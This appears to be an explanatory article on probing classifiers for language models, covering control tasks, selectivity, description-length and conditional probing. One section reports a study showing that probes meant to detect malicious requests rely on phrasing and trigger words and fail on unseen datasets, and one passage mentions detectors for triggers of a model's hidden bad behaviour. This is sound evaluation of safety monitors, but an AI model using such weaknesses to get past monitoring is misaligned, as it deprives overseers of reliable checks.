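# Conditional probing and affirmative and negative query pairs as tests of what a language model stores about a concept

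## What a probe is, and three meanings of "the model stores a concept"

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next word. In between, it computes a great many unlabeled intermediate values. Probing relates those values to properties that people have names for. A researcher chooses a property of the text, such as whether a word is a verb or whether a passage is about birds, and trains a small classifier (the probe) to predict it from the intermediate values alone. If the probe predicts well on text outside its training data, the values carry information about the property.

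Such a result is weaker evidence if something else could have produced it. For example, the values may only identify the word, and the word may be enough to guess the property. Conditional probing addresses this by giving the probe the word's identity from the start and measuring how much the model's internal values improve its predictions. Pairs of affirmative and negative queries, which are inputs that differ only in a concept, its truth or its negation, also help find single units of the network that respond to the concept rather than to the phrasing around it. Both methods are useful when someone has edited a model, pruned it or trained it to forget something, and wants to know whether it still stores a concept. But "stores a concept" can mean several things, and each requires different evidence.

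### From text to activations

Most language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the process. The model first looks up each token in a table that gives every item in the vocabulary a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates each token's vector in turn. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its layers output about 131,000 numbers for each token, not counting the values computed inside them.

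Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, while the feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector that is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^l$ is the output of attention and $m_i^l$ the output of the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

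The layers matter because they make a word's vector depend on its context. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* uses the word "record" as an example because it can be a noun or a verb. The table lookup gives "record" the same vector in "She broke the record" and "They record the show". Attention then mixes in information from "broke the" in the first sentence and from "They" in the second, so the two vectors differ from that point on. One can test whether they differ in a way that tracks noun and verb.

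A probe on a word's vector can use a clue from the context only if the model had access to that clue when it computed the vector. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives the example "love is blind", where only the context makes clear that "love" is a noun. In a model like Gaperon, each position receives information from earlier positions only, so the vector for "love" cannot contain information from "is blind", and no probe on that vector could do better than guess from the word. RoBERTa, an older model that Hewitt probed, does not have this limit because its attention runs in both directions.

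Inside the MLP, the computation in its classic form is

$$m = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the token's vector to a much longer vector, the function $\sigma$ acts on each entry (in the original transformer it sets negative entries to zero), and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original length. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron, and its value for a given input at a given position is the neuron's activation. The vector of activations that a layer produces for a token or a text is a representation.

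Because $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, there is some reason to expect a single neuron to mean something by itself. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that this reason does not apply to individual coordinates of the residual stream. Even for neurons, the expectation often fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. A concept may therefore show up in one neuron or only as a pattern across many, which is why *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) treats neuron-level and layer-level explanations separately. Probing normally uses a whole layer, although a researcher can restrict the probe to chosen neurons.

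The model's weights are the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, the corresponding matrices in attention, and the lookup table. Training sets them, after which they are the same for every input. Activations exist only while the model is processing an input, and they change with each one.

### The probing classifier

The usual notation comes from *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). The original model is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$. Its representation of $x$ at layer $l$ is $f_l(x)$. The probe is a function $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$ to $\hat{z}$, a guess at the property of interest $z$. In the running example, $x$ is a sentence containing "record", $f_l(x)$ is the vector for that word after layer $l$, and $z$ is either noun or verb.

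The researcher begins by freezing the model, so that nothing in the experiment can alter its weights. The next step is to run the model on many sentences, save the vector for "record" from each, and write the correct label beside it. (In practice the data would cover all the words of an annotated corpus and not just one.) The researcher trains $g$ on part of this collection and tests it on the rest. The simplest common choice for $g$ is a linear probe:

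$$g(f_l(x)) = \mathrm{softmax}(W f_l(x) + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ belong to the probe and not to the model. Each row of $W$ produces a score for one label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. With two labels only the difference between the rows matters, and the formula reduces to

$$P(\text{verb} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot f_l(x) + c)}}$$

The probe multiplies each number in the vector by a coefficient in $w$, adds the products and the constant $c$, and predicts "verb" if the total is above zero. Geometrically, training the probe means fitting a flat boundary to separate the nouns from the verbs.

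Training adjusts $w$ and $c$ to minimize the average of $-\log P(\text{correct label})$. For a linear probe this problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probe has 4,097 adjustable values, and a linear boundary with that many can separate 4,097 points in general position under any labelling, including a random one. The held-out test is essential because a probe could score perfectly on the training sentences without learning anything that applies to new ones.

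Even the held-out score depends on the probe ($g$), the model ($f$), the data behind the model ($\mathcal{D}_O$) and the labelled data for the probe ($\mathcal{D}_P$), so Belinkov writes it as $\mathrm{Perf}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$. An accuracy of 87.8%, Belinkov's own example, cannot be called high or low without a control or baseline to compare it with.

Researchers were training such classifiers before transformers existed. Belinkov traces the approach to two papers from 2015. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers to read part of speech, case, gender, number and tense from word vectors in seven languages. These vectors were static, meaning each word had the same vector in every sentence. A probe would therefore have to give "record" the same label everywhere, so Köhn estimated the highest accuracy a probe could reach. In the same year Gupta,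 Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, predicted facts about countries and cities from word vectors and cut the error of a simple baseline by about 30%. The term "probe" appears in Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who attached linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which measure something without affecting it. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, borrowed the logic of studies that decode human brain activity. They wrote controlled sentences in which "school" either performs an action or undergoes it. A probe could tell the two apart 91% of the time from the vectors of a model sensitive to word order, but did no better than chance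 on averaged word vectors. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested sentence vectors for information about sentence length, which words occur, and their order.

### Decodable, used, stored

Suppose that a linear probe on layer 10 correctly labels "record" as a noun or a verb in 95% of held-out sentences. The claim that the model stores the difference between noun and verb could mean that the difference is decodable from the activations, that the model uses it, or that it is stored in the weights. The probe's accuracy supports only the first of these, and only under certain conditions.

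A concept is decodable if a probe of a stated kind can read it from the activations. The claim has to state the kind of probe because no layer can contain more information about a label than the input did. A layer can, however, put that information into a more convenient form. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw code. The code holds at least as much information, but a person could not spot the lion in it quickly enough. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their linear probes were wrong 99% of the time on the raw input and 31% of the time at the last block of layers. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent, since the concept may be present in a form that this kind of probe cannot read.

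Information can also be decodable as a by-product of something else. Adi and colleagues found that a classifier could predict a sentence's length from the plain average of its word vectors with 45% to 65% accuracy, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common length. Vectors cancel out more as more of them are averaged, so longer sentences have shorter average vectors, which the classifier could use. Replacing every word with a random one barely lowered the accuracy. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical probe that identifies a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Since many words nearly always belong to one category, the probe may be identifying the word and inferring the category from that. "Record" is a good test word because it can be a noun or a verb, so identifying the word isn't enough to determine its category.

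A model uses the difference between noun and verb if its output depends on that difference. Probing does not test this. Belinkov stresses that the researcher trains the model and the probe in two separate steps, and that the model's own task plays no part once the vectors are saved. The difference might be left over from an earlier layer and not used in any later computation. To test for use, the researcher has to intervene by changing the part of the activations that separates the noun "record" from the verb, letting the model run on, and checking whether its predictions move from words that follow a noun towards words that follow a verb. Recent work tends to distinguish between what a probe can decode and what the model uses. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), for instance, treats probe accuracy as a measure of decodability and makes no causal claims.

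Hewitt replies that whether a model uses the information often doesn't matter. People adapt language models and build their internal representations into other systems, so it is useful to know what someone could extract from them. That seems right for some purposes. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which simple linear detectors identified, almost without error, the inputs that triggered a model's hidden bad behaviour. Such a detector only requires the information to be decodable. But decodability is not enough for someone who has tried to remove a concept and wants to know whether the model can still act on it.

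A model stores a concept in its weights if it retains the concept even when it is not processing any input. The natural way to test this is to change the weights and observe the effect. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on the language model GPT-2 in which researchers altered weights in the middle-layer MLPs so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The prompt in such a test does not contain the answer, so it must come from the weights. With "record", by contrast, the sentence contains the clues, and the weights could store a way of using them to make a distinction. Changing a fact by editing one place does not prove that the fact was stored only there. Barez and colleagues note that transformers can hold the same information redundantly across many components, and that a component with a strong effect may be a small part of the mechanism.

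### Why a probe bears on the weights only indirectly

A representation $f_l(x; \theta)$ depends on both the input $x$ and the weights $\theta$. A probe's success may be due to the input, the weights or the probe's own training.

Alain and Bengio found a clear case in a small network for recognising handwritten digits. Before training, when the network's weights were still random, probes on its layers brought the error down from 8% to 2%. Those weights stored nothing about digits, but the images contained the information, the random layers happened to rearrange it helpfully, and the probe learned the rest from its labels.

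A probe that finds nothing on one set of inputs also cannot show that the weights lack the concept. A model that can answer detailed questions about birds might show little trace of them in its activations while it processes a paragraph about tax law, but a different prompt might activate the concept.

A researcher can study the weights more directly by varying them and holding everything else constant. For example, they can run the same sentences through a trained model and a randomly initialised copy, or through a model before and after an edit, and train a new probe of the same kind on each model's activations. Any difference in score beyond the noise from training and sampling then comes from the change in weights, but only through its effect on the activations for those sentences.

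## Separating what the model encodes from what the probe learns

The 87.8% score in Belinkov's example may mean little, because the labels might be so lopsided that always guessing the most common one would do almost as well, or the probe might have memorised its training data. Belinkov's review sorts the difficulties with probing into five groups: what to compare a score with, which classifier to use, how to get from correlation to causation, the gap between a dataset and the task it stands for, and the need to choose the property beforehand.

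### What to compare a score with

The simplest comparison is the majority baseline, the score from always guessing the most common label. A probe with 87.8% accuracy beats this baseline by less than three points if 85% of the test words are nouns, but by almost 38 points if the test words are split evenly between nouns and verbs.

A random-model baseline is the score of a new probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights. This baseline can be hard to beat. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model that gives each word a fixed vector and then mixes in context in two further layers. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the first contextual layer and 96.6% on the second, but it still reached 96.3% when the contextual layers were untrained. Judged by accuracy,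 training added almost nothing to ELMo's second layer.

Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes were identifying words and recalling the usual tag for each. To measure how well a probe can do this, they built a control task. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of 45 tags at random, in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the corpus, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "record" happens to draw "adverb", it counts as an adverb both in "She broke the record" and in "They record the show". Writing $C(v)$ for the tag of word $v$, the correct answer for a sentence is

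$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1,\dots,x_T) = (C(x_1),\dots,C(x_T))$$

Knowing grammar does not help with this task. The probe has to recognise each word and recall its arbitrary tag, so it can only guess at words that were not in its training data. The measure that Hewitt and Liang propose is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo's first contextual layer, probes with nearly identical accuracy differed greatly in selectivity:

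| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real tags and over 21 points on the random ones. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a popular way to restrain probes, but it did not reliably raise selectivity. With two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

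Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. The linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 on the first contextual layer, 31.4 on the second and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the second layer makes words harder to identify, so a probe that does well there must depend more on grammatical information that the model has computed. This is plausible, but the control task measures a probe's capacity to memorise, which doesn't show how much the probe memorised when it learned the real tags.

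The results were less clear for a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically. In the control version, each word type has a fixed rule that attaches it to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A simpler bilinear probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but scored only 89.0% on the real task. Hewitt and Liang accept that a more complex probe may be worth using here, because the simpler one could not extract some of the information about sentence structure.

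Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. The scores above imply that the same linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right on ELMo's first contextual layer, 65.2% on the second and 75.7% on the untrained network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that prompts the model instead of training a separate classifier on its vectors. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison by that measure, although an earlier test in the same paper had indicated the opposite.

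Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. The general method is to identify a shortcut the probe might take and randomise the labels while leaving that shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when transplanted. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The average margin was 0.284 in a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and 0.263 in a Qwen 2.5 model with 7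 billion.

Selectivity can also serve as the measure of decodability itself. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use it that way to follow 12 concepts through 19 training checkpoints of two models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They also apply the control task to a new quantity. "Optimization Engagement" (OE) measures how far the gradients of the next-word loss concentrate in the directions that a probe uses for a concept, compared with random directions. Subtracting the same measurement for a control probe gives "Concept Energy":

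$$\text{CE} = \text{OE}_{\text{real}} - \text{OE}_{\text{control}}$$

Without the subtraction, a rise might reflect only the model's changing ability to tell words apart. The first clear peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in selectivity for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger.

Another way to discount word identity is to leave the labels alone and change the representation. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues do this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits that a representation $R$ provides about a label $T$:

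$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once $R$ is known. A control function $c$ replaces $R$ with something that identifies only the word, such as a static word vector. The information gain is the difference:

$$\mathcal{G}(T,R,c) = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

In practice, one trains a probe on each version and subtracts their losses. Pimentel and colleagues did this for multilingual BERT, a transformer, in eleven languages, with fastText word vectors as the control. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. The fastText probe left 0.39 bits and the BERT probe 0.23, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. The estimate was positive in only five languages, and in Turkish it was −0.13 bits. A true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector also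 identifies the word. The negative estimates must come from BERT probes that fell further short of their ideal than the fastText probes did. For grammatical relations between words the gain was positive everywhere, but never more than about 12%. (The gain is also what $R$ adds once $c(R)$ is known, which makes it a close relative of conditional probing.)

### How powerful a probe should be

The case for simple probes is that they cannot do much of the work themselves, so their success says more about the representation. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the opposite policy. Let $p$ be the true probabilities of the labels given the representation, and $q$ the probe's. The probe's expected loss on new data is

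$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so $H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$ can underestimate the information in the representation but not overestimate it. A stronger probe brings the estimate closer to the truth, so one should use the best available. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks for each estimate and kept the one that did best on validation data.

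On this view, asking whether the representation encodes grammar or the probe has learned the task is a mistake, since a probe can only learn the task from information in the representation. Pimentel and colleagues also object that control tasks are unlike real language, because they give a word the same label everywhere, while a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table with no trained parameters solves a control task as well as anything can. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

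Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply by rearranging the same equation:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

A low loss can come from a representation with a lot of information or from a probe that fits its data closely, so it makes sense to ask, as Hewitt and Liang do, which of the two is responsible. The question matters when comparing representations, since one may score better only because it was easier for the probe to fit. It is a weaker reason to avoid strong probes on a single representation, where $I(T;R)$ is fixed and a lower loss can only mean a better fit.

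Zhu and Rudzicz also conclude that control tasks and control functions are practically equivalent, and Belinkov repeats this, but the evidence does not fully support it. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between selectivity and information gain was only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because accuracy and loss correlated about as weakly with each other under the same control. Their proof also assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, but in Hewitt and Liang's design the word determines the label and can be identified from its vector, which is how a probe could get 92.8% of the random tags right.

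Pimentel and colleagues themselves raise a more serious difficulty. A model cannot add to the information in its input, so a perfect probe on a whole sentence's representations would measure a fact about language and not about the model. They suggest that researchers measure how easy the information is to extract, but leave open how to do it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a way to separate what the model encodes from what the probe learns. Suppose Alice has the representations $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$, while Bob has only the representations. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to know every label. If they share a probe that assigns probability $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ to the correct label, she must send $-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$ bits. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the description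 length must also include the bits needed to convey it to him.

In the "online" version, Alice sends the labels in portions. She sends the first 0.1% without any compression, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to compress the next portion, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until Bob has all the labels. Suppose that there are $K$ possible labels and $S$ portions $B_1,\dots,B_S$, that the first portion holds $n_1$ labels, and that $q_j$ is the probe trained on the first $j$ portions. The total is then

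$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \; \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Once a few examples are enough to reveal the pattern, the remaining labels take few bits to send, whereas a probe that has to memorise each word separately keeps needing many bits for longer. A "variational" version directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights by adding $\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)$ to the expected number of bits for the labels, where $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights agreed in advance and $\beta$ is the distribution after training.

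Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe that has two hidden layers:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. Eight of the ten probe designs tested on that layer were more accurate on the random tags, but the code was never shorter for the random tags. The variational version also prunes the probe during training. On the first contextual layer, it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

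Code length also separates trained models from random ones more sharply than accuracy does. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy on the first contextual layer was 97.8% for trained ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random upper layers, while the online codes were 192 and 294 kilobits. An exception is coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the variational code on the second layer was slightly longer for the trained model (56.8 kilobits against 54.3).

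Other proposals treat simplicity and accuracy as a trade-off. *Pareto Probing* (2020) trains many probes on each representation and keeps those that no other probe beats on both simplicity and accuracy. The area under the resulting curve summarises the representation, but it is finite only if the researcher caps the complexity. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) measures complexity in bits so that different types of probe can be compared. Its own probe switches off some of the model's weights instead of using the usual kind of separate classifier.

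Researchers also disagree about whether a linear probe shows what the model could use. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) points out that nearly all computation between layers is nonlinear, so later layers may be able to use information that a linear probe misses. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) recommends that the probe copy the part of the model that would take the representation as input. Such a probe is linear at the final layer of the many models that apply a linear map and a softmax there, but it is usually nonlinear at other layers.

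Specifying the question resolves much of this dispute. Description length measures how readily a property can be read, and using a copy of the next component as the probe tests what that component could use. Checking whether a deleted concept is gone requires the strongest probe that can be trained, because a weak one could miss what is left.

### From correlation to causation

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information a probe recovers. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by making a property useless during training and then probing for it. They trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They took a standard dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs and kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense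 is the same in every example of this "control dataset", it cannot help with the answer.

A probe could still predict tense from the resulting sentence vectors. For one model, a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the same network was trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. The majority baseline was 50%. The probe's training and test sets used different words to carry the tense, so memorising individual words does not explain the result.

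Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the figures fell to about 63% and 64%. They then trained networks on a task without natural language, which was to detect whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings and was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect its presence well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors retained less of this information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity passes on some of its input whether or not the task requires it.

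Control datasets only work if the researcher can train the model from scratch on filtered data, which is rarely practical for a large language model. Researchers can instead intervene on the activations of a trained model. Amnesic probing, for example, removes a property from them. Belinkov notes that such experiments have produced conflicting results about whether probes find features that the model uses.

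### When the dataset is not the task

A probe learns a concept such as "tense" or "harmfulness" from examples, so conclusions about the concept are only as good as those examples. One risk is having too few. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, start with a small pilot study that compares two probes. They then use a bound from learning theory to find how many examples would keep the error in each probe's score within half the difference between the two scores. They calculate that a linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers needs about 40,000 examples to keep the error at or below 0.05.

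That calculation appears to contain a mistake. A probe with 4,097 weights, each with $2^{32}$ possible values, has $(2^{32})^{4097}$ possible configurations, but Zhu and colleagues count $2^{32} \times 4097$. With the larger count, the bound on the error exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. Their experiments support the method better. In their case studies, the recommended sizes always gave more than an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two probes.

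A large sample can still represent the task poorly. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes that detect malicious requests, which other researchers had proposed as a safety measure. They tested seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probe was a support vector machine, a standard classifier, that took as input the last layer's vector for the last token of the request. They trained it on ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and malicious questions from one of two collections. The table gives the range of accuracy across all models and both collections.

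| Test data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training datasets | 98.8–100.0 |
| Dolly (ordinary requests, unseen dataset) | 79.2–95.2 |
| HarmBench (malicious requests, unseen dataset) | 0.0–30.5 |
| AdvBench (malicious requests, unseen dataset) | 0.4–43.4 |

Every request in HarmBench is malicious, so an accuracy of zero means that the probe classified all of them as harmless. Such a probe is useless as a detector at that threshold. But accuracy at one threshold doesn't show whether the malicious requests still scored higher than the ordinary ones. If they did, moving the threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy.

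To find out what the probes had learned, Wang, Wei and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on n-grams. These classifiers use only the words and short word sequences in a request, with no access to the language model. On held-out data from familiar datasets, they scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so vocabulary alone was enough to do well on that test. This does not prove that the probes relied on vocabulary. The n-gram comparison also covers only familiar data, so it does not show which method works better on new datasets.

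Other tests examined more directly what the probes used. GPT-4o rewrote the malicious requests to be harmless while keeping their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to change their phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also misclassified as malicious 40% to 80% of a set of safe questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Paraphrasing by GPT-4o may change more than the form of a request, but together the results suggest that the probes relied heavily on phrasing and trigger words.

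A more powerful probe with a hidden layer of 100 units also failed on the rewritten requests, and probes on earlier layers failed on an unseen dataset. Yet three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time when asked whether a request was safe, including on HarmBench and AdvBench. These models could evidently distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones, but the probes had learned a different distinction that happened to match this one in the training data.

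A control task would probably not have exposed this, because random labels remove the link between label and phrasing along with the link between label and harm. A probe that depends entirely on phrasing would do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, giving it the high selectivity that Barez and colleagues take as a sign that a representation encodes the target property. Description length has the same weakness, because an easy shortcut has a short code. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has seen benchmark questions before, therefore requires both a control task with random labels and a comparison with the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

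### Properties chosen in advance

Belinkov's last concern is that a probe can test only for a property that someone has already defined and labelled, and the available labels are often limited to English and to certain properties. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) covers more languages, with a control task for the part-of-speech dataset MasakhaPOS, but it also starts from a fixed set of tags. Belinkov mentions that Michael, Botha and Tenney tried to avoid this by letting a probe form its own clusters while it learned to predict a property. Some clusters matched known categories, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and others matched nothing that datasets usually label. A model may thus draw different distinctions from the researcher's, so a probe that fails to detect "harmful" might have succeeded with a slightly different category.

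## Conditional probing: measuring what a representation adds to a baseline

To discount word identity, Pimentel and colleagues trained one probe on BERT's vectors and another on static word vectors, then compared their losses. Researchers call this baselined probing, which subtracts probe performance on a baseline from probe performance on the representation. The subtraction makes sense if the representation contains everything in the baseline and perhaps something more, but it can mislead badly if each contains information that the other lacks.

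Hewitt shows this with an imaginary representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when it differs from the word's most common one, and is a vector of zeros otherwise. In Hewitt's example sentence, "record" appears both as a noun and as a verb. The baseline, a probe on static word vectors, must give both occurrences the same tag, and it labels 75% of the words correctly. A probe on the imaginary representation labels only 25% correctly, so baselined probing puts the representation's value at −50 points. But those 25% are the words the baseline gets wrong, so a probe with access to both vectors could label every word correctly, 25 points better than the baseline alone.

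Real models may do something similar in a milder form. A deep layer could lose information about which word is at a position while gaining information about how the sentence uses that word, and baselined probing would show only the net result.

### Giving the baseline to both probes

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose a small change to the experiment. Let $B$ be the baseline vector, such as the static vector for "record", and let $\phi(X)$ be the representation under study, such as the vector for "record" after layer 10. One probe takes $[B;\phi(X)]$, the two vectors joined end to end. The other takes $[B;\mathbf{0}]$, with zeros in place of the representation. The conditional score is the difference in performance:

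$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

Both probes receive the baseline, so the representation's score doesn't depend on whether it repeats information from the baseline. The zeros are only a placeholder; any other constant would work, as would training the second probe on $B$ alone.

The word "conditional" comes from probability theory, where conditioning on a variable means treating its value as known. Here that variable is the baseline. The word does not refer to prompting, because the language model processes the same text for both probes and only the input to the probe changes.

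An artificial example shows how much the two methods' results can differ. Let the label $Y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The baseline $B$ matches $Y$ 90% of the time, with errors equally likely for either value of $Y$. The representation $\phi$ equals $Y$ wherever $B$ is wrong and 0 everywhere else. With logarithms to base 2, the probe's average loss is the remaining uncertainty about $Y$ in bits.

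With no input, the probe can only guess, and 1 bit remains. With $B$ alone, the best policy is to give 90% probability to the value of $B$, which leaves

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

With $\phi$ alone, the probe can identify $Y$ in the tenth of cases where $\phi$ is not zero and does no better than chance in the rest, so 0.9 bits of uncertainty about $Y$ remain. With both inputs, an affine probe (one that computes a weighted sum plus a constant) can use the score $sB + 2s\phi$, with $s > 0$. When $B$ is right, $\phi = 0$ and the score is $sY$. When $B$ is wrong, $B = -Y$ and $\phi = Y$, so the score is $-sY + 2sY = sY$. The score always has the correct sign, and the loss approaches zero as $s$ grows.

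| Input to the probe | Bits remaining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 50% |
| $\phi$ | 0.900 | 55% |
| $B$ | 0.469 | 90% |
| $B$ and $\phi$ | 0.000 | 100% |

On its own, $\phi$ provides 0.100 bits and $B$ provides 0.531, so the baselined score is 0.100 − 0.531 = −0.431 bits. The conditional score is 0.469 − 0 = +0.469 bits. The baselined score makes the representation look much worse than the baseline, even though the representation supplies everything the baseline lacks.

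### What the difference estimates

These scores are estimates of a quantity from a theory of usable information by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. The theory starts with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of functions that an observer may use to make predictions, called a predictive family. In probing, $\mathcal{V}$ might be all affine probes. The uncertainty that remains about $Y$ once the observer has some variable $R$ is the $\mathcal{V}$-entropy:

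$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](y)\right]$$

Here $f[r](y)$ is the probability that $f$ gives to the correct label $y$ on receiving $r$. The infimum, $\inf$, is the lowest average loss that functions in the family can reach or approach. $\mathcal{V}$-information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

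The arrow shows that the quantity depends on direction. It may be easy to predict $Y$ from $X$ even if it is hard to predict $X$ from $Y$. Cryptography, for example, relies on functions that are easy to compute but very hard to invert.

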